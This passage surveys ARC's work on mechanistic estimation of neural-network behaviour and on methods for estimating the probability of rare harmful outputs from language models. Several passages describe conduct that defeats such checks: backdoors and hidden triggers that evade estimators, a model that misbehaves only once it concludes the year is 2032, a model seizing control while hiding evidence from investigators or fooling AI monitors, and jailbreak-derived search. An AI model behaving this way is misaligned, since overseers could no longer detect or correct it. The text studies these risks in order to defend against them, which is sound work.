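The difference matters most for small unexplained effects. In a worst-case proof, one must assume that these effects add up, but in a heuristic estimate one can treat them as independent. ARC has made such an estimate for the transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. ARC roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

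ARC hopes to justify confidence in an estimate by searching thoroughly for structure that would change it. This gives weaker assurance than a 95% confidence level, because there is no agreed way to show that a search was thorough enough.

### Surprise accounting

ARC measures how much an explanation explains by how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit.

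total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the choices that had to turn out right for the explanation to work, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation. They correspond to the length and tightness of a compact proof. Because both are in bits, we can add them and rank any two explanations by their totals.

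ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs. Each half of the circuit is a tree of seven AND and OR gates that reads all eight inputs, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE on every input.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
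|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs has an even chance of giving TRUE, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise.

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR instead of an AND takes one bit. Knowing this explains much of the gate's behaviour but doesn't prove that it will output TRUE, since one combination gives FALSE.

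The NOT gates follow a pattern across 15 pairs of matching wires. In each of the eight pairs that carry the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern means that matching wires start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1.

We have not yet noticed a pattern in the AND and OR gates, so we treat each gate as equally likely to be either. If we write TRUE as 1 and FALSE as −1, such a gate outputs (x + y)/2 on average for inputs x and y. So if matching inputs have correlation r, matching outputs have correlation (r + r)/4 = r/2. Three levels of gates shrink the correlation from −1 to −0.125, and the final OR outputs TRUE with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The remaining surprise falls by just over 15 bits, which barely offsets the bits the explanation adds.

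Finally, each AND gate in one half matches an OR gate in the other. Describing this pattern takes seven bits. By De Morgan's laws, one half therefore computes the opposite of the other, so one of them is always true. No surprise remains, and in this case the explanation is also a proof.

ARC knows that 23 bits is about the best possible because it built the circuit by choosing one half at random and making a negated copy. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to look for a better explanation. For a trained network, someone would first have to work out how much selection the training applied.

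The method also gives a reason to accept a lookup table as an explanation when a network has memorised unrelated facts. The table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total.

ARC has proposed using gradient descent to find explanations automatically by reducing the total surprise. One difficulty is that the NOT pattern in the circuit is an essential step towards the full explanation, but by itself lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A search guided only by the total could therefore easily miss it.

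### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has compared its estimates with those from random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the matching sampling principle, which is roughly the conjecture that analysing the weights can always do at least as well as sampling.

Suppose we want a network's average output over all inputs of n bits. Running it on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. For ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs. According to the principle, every network design has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation not much longer than the weights themselves. Given that explanation and any ε, the estimator meets three conditions:

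1. It takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output.
3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it works the answer out from the network's structure.

In this form the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could just state the average. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must then give the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and there are usually far too many contexts for the explanation to list the average for each. The error only has to be small on average over the contexts, so the estimate for a particular context may be badly wrong.

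#### Reasons to expect it to hold

A circuit with 100 input bits might have a true average output of 0.49 when the simplest heuristic estimate is 0.5. A sample of about 10,000 inputs can reveal the difference. ARC argues that a gap this large must have a cause. Different parts of the circuit may be correlated because they use the same inputs, and the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can run the 1,024 cases.

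If the estimator had time for only 512 of those cases, it would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC aims to match sampling in general. ARC expects much larger gains on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions are all true. If each has a probability of one in a million and they are known to be independent, the estimated probability of a catastrophic output is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the combined event would take around 10¹⁸.

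The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If a single cause made all three true on one input in a billion, their separate probabilities would hardly change, but the true risk would be at least a billion times the estimate.

#### Finding the explanation

A developer can't use an explanation without a way to find it, so ARC also states a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains. This algorithm has access to the same random numbers as the training process and takes about as long. It would roughly double the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

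The estimates are accurate on average over the random choices in training because of how the explaining algorithm works. The estimator does not have to check that the explanation is true. An explanation therefore differs from a certificate, which anyone can check without trusting its producer.

### What "mechanistic" means

Sampling already satisfies the first two conditions on average, so the principle would be trivial without the third. But the third condition relies on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined, so no one can yet fully prove or refute the principle.

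*Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with an estimator whose explanation suggests an average of 0 and gives no other information. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, because it treats the other inputs as similar. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for n = 20, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the original guess of 0 for all the others. If the network does output 1 everywhere, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator is not allowed to return 1 until it has that explanation.

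Ignoring such strong evidence makes sense if the network might behave well only on the inputs that people test. The rule also applies to a network's parts. *A Mike's-Eye View*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, says that a correlation between two units on 100 samples is no reason to assume that they are correlated in general. An estimator may still examine randomly chosen inputs, provided it does not treat them as typical of the rest.

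The post also gives an example from number theory. Each whole number has the value 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value of the numbers up to 2³⁰. A sample of 1,000 numbers gives an estimate with an error of about 0.03. The mechanistic approach presumes that the values average zero and are unrelated to one another, so its estimate starts at 0, and checking 1,000 numbers can change it by at most about a millionth. If the values behave like independent coin tosses, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, so this estimate is far more accurate than the one from the sample. If they don't, it could be badly wrong, and the calculation would not reveal this.

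### Cumulant propagation

ARC's best-developed estimator is cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in the 2022 paper. It describes the distribution of a network's activations with a few summary numbers, called cumulants, and calculates how each layer changes them. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, which measure how much each unit varies and how strongly pairs of units vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero.

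A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂)

y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

To estimate the average of y without running the network:

1. The sums inside h₁ and h₂ are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25. Their covariance is 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0.
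2. A ReLU turns a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ into one with mean 0.40σ and variance 0.34σ². So h₁ and h₂ each have a mean of about 1.99 and a variance of about 8.52.
3. The difference h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 17.04, so its standard deviation is 4.13.
4. If we treat this difference as normally distributed, the last ReLU has a mean of 0.40 × 4.13, or about 1.65.

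The exact answer is 5/(2√π), or about 1.41. The estimate is too high because h₁ − h₂ is not normally distributed; for example, it is exactly zero on a quarter of all inputs. Its third-order cumulant is zero by symmetry, and including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to about 1.56.

Wide networks suit the method because each unit adds up hundreds of small contributions, and such sums are usually close to normal. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a maximum order K. The affine steps change cumulants in an exactly known way. The algorithm approximates the activation functions with the first terms of a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials that fits best where the unit's input usually falls.

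The memory needed grows quickly with K. At width 256, a layer has about 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many of these are duplicates because the order of the units does not matter.

### Results for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm that can outperform sampling. The MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) have random weights, as they do before training, and their inputs are normally distributed. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over all inputs. The researchers average over many networks only afterwards, when they calculate the mean squared error.

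Cumulant propagation fails when applied directly because some of the terms it drops don't shrink as the network gets wider. The covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n for a network of width n, so terms that involve only different units become negligible in wide networks. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which stays large. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate cumulants of powers of the activations, such as h², separately. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarises the cumulants of the next order. For K = 1, this is the total variance of the layer. With these two changes, the mean squared error shrank in proportion to 1/nᴷ for large widths, whereas without them the error stayed about the same however wide the network was.

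#### The theorems

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for a mean squared error of order ε², and each run takes about n² operations for a network of width n, so the total is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm matches this, provided ε does not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. A version that stores the cumulants in compressed form is faster by a factor of n, taking time of order n/ε². This speedup also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n², so it applies only to fairly precise estimates. At width 256, sampling needs about 65,000 runs to reach a mean squared error of order 1/n².

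The proofs cover only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect to be able to extend them. The proofs also treat the number of layers as fixed and ignore constant factors, so they guarantee an advantage for sufficiently wide networks without showing how wide the networks must be.

#### The experiments

The experiments used ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths of up to 256. Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. For networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations.

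The advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. At width 256, the compressed versions were around 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight layers, they became worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, so a wider network should restore the advantage.

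These comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding duplicate calculations that the current software still performs. In wall-clock time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. The researchers did not seriously try to optimise the software for speed.

#### Rare outputs

The advantage over sampling is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the step's input exceeds 3. With K = 3, their algorithm used about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 samples.

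A sample of that size is nearly useless for probabilities well below 1 in 5,695. Below that level, guessing zero gives a smaller error on average. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, and it beat every other method in the comparison until the probability fell to about 1 in 57 million.

The rare events in this test occur when many small contributions happen to push a unit unusually far in one direction. A backdoor in a trained model activates rarely because somebody has arranged the weights to respond to one particular trigger. This may hardly affect the low-order cumulants, so an estimator that stops at third order could miss the backdoor.

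#### Training on an estimate

The estimates are differentiable, so gradient descent can use them to adjust a network's weights. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by reducing the estimated difference between them, instead of the difference on sampled inputs. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

ARC is interested in estimating average behaviour without samples because ordinary training teaches a model nothing about a disaster that never occurs in the training samples. Training on an estimate that included the disaster's probability could teach the model to avoid it. But the estimate would have to stay accurate as the weights changed, and the guarantees cover only random weights. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be one reason for the lower efficiency.

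### Progress on trained networks

ARC compares its result for random networks to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so an estimator that could update its explanation after each training step would end up with an explanation of the trained network. ARC expects these updates to be much harder than the random case.

Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are too many to track them all, so the explanation would have to identify the ones that matter. One idea is to describe a structured random process that could plausibly have produced the trained weights, and then treat the weights as a typical result of it. ARC says this does not quite work as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse. A useful explanation would then have to describe the scrambled result rather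 than the weights.

The most detailed attempt is for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC approximates the output by a polynomial in the inputs and uses the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation, because it thinks an algorithm could learn them during training. The cumulants of the output are infinite sums of products of those coefficients. In 2025 ARC could approximate these sums by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for other cases.

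In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), ARC's executive director, writes that ARC cannot yet explain "even the simplest networks" and that explaining the models in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. AlgZoo is ARC's collection of small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. One of them has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest number in a list. A commenter claims to have calculated the exact accuracy of several AlgZoo models from their weights, but the code is private, so readers cannot check this.

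ARC is also seeking better estimates for random networks through a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, because its own methods "break down as the depth grows". ARC allows any method, including sampling, but strongly expects the best to be mechanistic. The warm-up round used networks 256 units wide with eight hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the next round increased the depth to 32 layers, and the current one uses networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. Entries close on 17 October 2026.

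The leading entries in the warm-up round appear to have combined cumulant propagation with small trained networks that correct its estimates. A trained correction relies on new networks resembling the ones it was trained on. That is a reasonable assumption in a contest where all the weights come from the same random process, but a mechanistic estimator is supposed to avoid assumptions of this kind.

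### Objections and ARC's replies

A researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025 has since published a detailed criticism of its plans. The main objection concerns what an explanation may assume. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and studying the weights will not reveal a deeper reason. Any explanation has to assume such facts. But an explanation that also assumes the model behaves well whenever it is prompted to would be assuming what people want to check.

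A related problem is deciding how much to explain. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. An algorithm rewarded for good explanations might use up its computing power deriving Newton's theory before it explained anything relevant to safety.

By 2026, ARC had changed its position. It now holds that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation, and that only facts about the outside world may come from data. "The model always behaves well" is not such a fact, because stating it precisely would be about as complicated as describing the model. ARC also now wants one explanation, roughly as large as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned, and no longer plans to limit what gets explained. The estimator would handle the remaining unstructured detail by computing for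 longer.

This reply makes the programme easier to test but explanations harder to find. The first of Christiano's two bets is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result they have studied. The critic is more doubtful and cites the Hadamard conjecture, which says that certain square tables of 1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

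Christiano's second bet is that finding an explanation for a network is not much harder than training it. He thinks this is less than 50% likely, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The critic puts the chance close to zero.

#### Real data

Even a perfect estimator for normally distributed inputs would not be enough for a chatbot, because nobody has a formula for what users will type. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes learning the input distribution from samples and then analysing the network mechanistically on the learned distribution. In the simplest case, the inputs are normally distributed with an unknown mean. The estimator uses the samples to estimate that mean, then calculates the network's average output from it. The expected squared error is still inversely proportional to the number of samples, but it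 can be smaller than the error from running the network on the same samples and averaging its outputs.

The post defends learning about the inputs from samples, though this might seem to break the rule against trusting unseen cases. It argues that training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the outside world in this way. The post makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data, and says that ARC has spent very little time on these problems.

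For text, the description of the inputs would probably have to be another large network, trained on real data to generate realistic prompts. Someone would then have to explain that network too. If a model also runs code or searches the web, the explanation needs facts about those tools. ARC plans to learn such facts by prediction, but has not yet demonstrated this.

#### What the estimator would be asked

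To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, developers also need a mathematical function that detects one. ARC suggests using a group of AI systems that investigate each output at length, but notes that a cleverer model could fool them.

The explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network, so people could not learn from it what the model is trying to do. They would get only numerical answers to precise questions. In Christiano's example, someone asks how likely it is that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong. The estimate should rise sharply if the model starts trying to take control. It would not rise if the model could hide the evidence from any investigation, and Christiano says that solving this problem would need further philosophical work.

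Checking the estimates would also be difficult. Developers could compare estimates for common events with samples, but relying on estimates for rare events would mean assuming that the estimator is equally accurate for them.

The plan requires ARC's software to follow a network's training from the beginning, but companies may prefer to keep adapting a base model they already have. The critic thinks ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new one. A more basic obstacle is that ARC currently has no method it could apply to a large trained model. Christiano expects that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

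## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A test of a million inputs will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs on one input in a billion. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below three in a million, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would fail about once a day. To estimate such a rate, researchers must either make the failure more common in their samples or calculate its probability from events they can observe.

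### Three conditions at once

In ARC's example from the previous section, about three million samples were enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, because a catastrophe required three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Three million is a bare minimum. With a million samples per condition, each condition occurs once on average, but there is a 75% chance that at least one never occurs and the estimate is therefore zero. With 100 million samples per condition, the typical error falls to about 17%, and the total of 300 million samples is still far below the 10¹⁸ that plain sampling would need.

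If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, and the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸, which assumes independence, is too low by a factor of 10¹². Testers could discover this by checking all three conditions on the same inputs. In a sample of three million, they would expect about three inputs to meet every condition, whereas they would almost certainly find none if the conditions were independent.

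A common cause that acts on only one input in a billion, as in the previous section, is much harder to detect. Three million samples have a 0.3% chance of including such an input. So samples of this size can't establish that the conditions are independent, which would require a reason based on how the network works.

### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used a harmless event as the "failure", which occurred when the model's top choice for the next token was a particular target token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words in random order, with each token drawn independently.

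Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to measure the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to roughly 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the failure is more common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a model fails only when three particular words appear, each independently with probability 1/100. The failure rate is one in a million. If we raise each word's probability to 1/2, one sample in eight is a failure. We count each failure as (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008, the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. The average over all samples is 0.000008/8, or one in a million. With a thousand samples, the typical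 error is about 8%.

The difficulty is finding a good altered distribution. Wu and Hilton tried two ways:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the target's score. It makes the helpful tokens more likely, draws new samples and repeats. Because it treats positions separately, it can miss a target that needs, for example, two matching tokens.
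- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through complete inputs. Each step proposes replacing one token, again guided by gradients, and a rule for accepting or rejecting the change makes the walk favour inputs with a high target score. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from a method for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safety training.

#### Activation extrapolation

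The other methods run the model on ordinary inputs, estimate the distribution of its activations or scores, and extrapolate to unobserved values, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures how far the target's score is below the highest score. It models this gap as roughly normally distributed and calculates the probability that the gap is zero or less.

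Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the activation vectors just before the final step and splits each into a part along one direction, chosen for its importance to the target, and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 real vectors give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Sorting the parts allows QLD to count the combinations that produce the target without building them all.

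The gain depends on how much each part of the split contributes to the target. If both parts contribute equally to a target with probability 10⁻⁸, about 10,000 samples can be enough instead of 100 million. If only one part contributes, QLD is no better than plain sampling.

#### The ranking

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

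A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.40, and one ten times too low scores 6.70. The table gives average scores over the eight distributions.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling scored best on every model, but even its best average scores are close to the score for an estimate ten times too high. Of the two importance sampling methods, ITGIS did better on the smallest model and MHIS did better on the two larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. The methods did not use quite the same amount of computation, since importance sampling needed gradients and a separate set of runs for each target, while QLD reused one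 set of runs for all targets.

QLD was the method inspired by ARC's presumption of independence, so the result was a setback for that approach. Many more samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it still performed worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that its independence assumption was poor.

### When searching for failures doesn't work

Searching did well in this experiment because a gradient showed which tokens would raise the target's score, and because the inputs came from simple distributions whose exact probabilities were known.

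We can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that the standard hash function SHA-256 maps to a chosen 256-bit output, but if we treat the output as random, we can estimate its probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶. A backdoor hidden in a neural network can be equally hard to find by search.

Failures can also be too scattered to estimate reliably. Suppose a million unrelated inputs each cause a failure, and each occurs with probability 10⁻¹⁵, so the total failure probability is 10⁻⁹. A search that finds ten of them accounts for only 10⁻¹⁴. Importance sampling is still correct on average if its altered distribution can produce all the failures, but nearly every run may give an estimate that is far too low, while a rare run gives a huge one.

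*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it invented newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies. Hilton suggests randomising details that testers can't predict, such as the president's name, so that at least a few inputs are convincing. An estimator might then identify three units that each check one detail and calculate that the model would misbehave if all three were active, even if nobody knew what would activate them. No existing method does this, and quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) analyses only the end of the network.

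Methods that don't rely on search would also be more useful for ARC's idea of training a model on an estimate of its failure probability. Training on an importance sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do.

### A second look at the ranking

Many of the importance-sampling estimates were exactly zero because the search never found an input that produced the target token. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Someone estimating an unknown risk couldn't make this adjustment, because they wouldn't have true probabilities to fit the formula to.

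In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the same methods without this adjustment, using a measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The importance-sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates were too high, especially for those tokens.

They also introduced a method based on multilevel splitting, a technique from physics. It starts with a population of activation vectors and keeps those for which the target output comes closest to scoring highest. It then copies the survivors, changes the copies at random and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the vectors pass at each of eight thresholds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁸. The random changes follow a distribution fitted to real activations, in which extreme values are more likely than in a normal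 distribution.

When the measure penalised high and low estimates about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better than the new method when the measure penalised low estimates much more heavily, because QLD's errors were mostly overestimates. A developer who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a disaster might therefore prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate.

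Some of the error may come from the "true" probabilities. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found this sampling error too small to explain the differences between the methods. They warn that some activations in their samples may not correspond to any text, and that nobody has tested the method on larger models.

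### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

A chatbot can answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured this with 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

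To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model. They computed the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, then added a multiple of that difference to its activations while it wrote its answer. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. To keep these weights from becoming extreme, they could blend the two versions' probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

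The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it did not check the rarest cases. One reported estimate, for the model Phi-4, is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is far too small for the researchers to verify by sampling.

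A paraphrase of one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk through complete answers instead of an unsafe model. Each step cuts an answer at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a chosen property. Combining samples from walks that favour the property to different degrees gives estimates for both typical and extreme values. The paper demonstrates the method on an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, where the rare event is a story that is very hard to read.

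### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses the probabilities for individual queries to predict what will happen when a model receives many more of them. If p is the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, its score is

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. The researchers assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ nearly linear in ψ when ψ is large. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

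Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is this minimum chance, −ln p falls by a third from the first group to the second, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest of 10,000 queries should have about a 0.2% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 1.7% chance.

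The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest value of p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most tests, p was the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful text, which is quick to compute.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits the whole distribution instead of only its tail. If the 72% and the 1.7 refer to the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

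In a smaller test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key word from the instructions. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 queries. When they started from 1,000 queries, the average error was a factor of 20.

The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of queries but have not tested this. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same distribution, so the results do not show what happens when users change their behaviour.

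### What each method assumes

| Method | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying separate probabilities | The conditions are independent, even on inputs too rare to sample. | A common cause makes the estimate far too low. |
| Importance sampling over inputs | The altered distribution produces most kinds of failure often enough to sample. | The estimate is zero or far too low. |
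| Importance sampling with an unsafe model | The unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. | The samples miss other kinds, and the result does not carry over to new prompts. |
| QLD | Two parts of the activations vary independently. | The estimates were too high for the rarest tokens in the tests. |
| Multilevel splitting on activations | The fitted distribution is accurate far from the observed activations. | The fit is wrong there, or no text produces those activations. |
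| Extreme-value forecast | The trend among the ten riskiest queries continues, and later queries come from the same distribution. | A separate trigger leaves no trace in those ten queries. |

Importance sampling is a sensible first choice when failures are easy to find, because each failure it counts is real and can be inspected. It provides little reassurance that a model has no deliberately hidden trigger. Methods that use the model's internals might eventually do better, but QLD and splitting have been tested only on small transformers, and cumulant propagation has been tested on rare outputs only in random networks.

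### Signs that an estimate should not be trusted

- The estimate is exactly zero. For a search, this may only mean that it found nothing.
- One or two samples supply most of the total. If a single weighted sample contributes 90% of an estimate, another run without a similar sample would give a tenth of the value.
- Methods with different assumptions disagree by orders of magnitude. Averaging their results does not reveal which assumption is wrong.
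- The only evidence of independence is a lack of correlation. Two quantities can be uncorrelated overall and still reach extreme values on the same inputs.
- The result is stable, but nobody has compared it with a known probability. QLD settled on inaccurate values as its sample grew.
- The method has passed tests only on failures common enough to sample. Its errors may be much larger for rarer ones.
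- Removing one of the ten riskiest queries changes the forecast substantially, or the forecast extends more than a thousandfold beyond the test.
- The developer adjusted the estimates using true probabilities that would not be available in real use.
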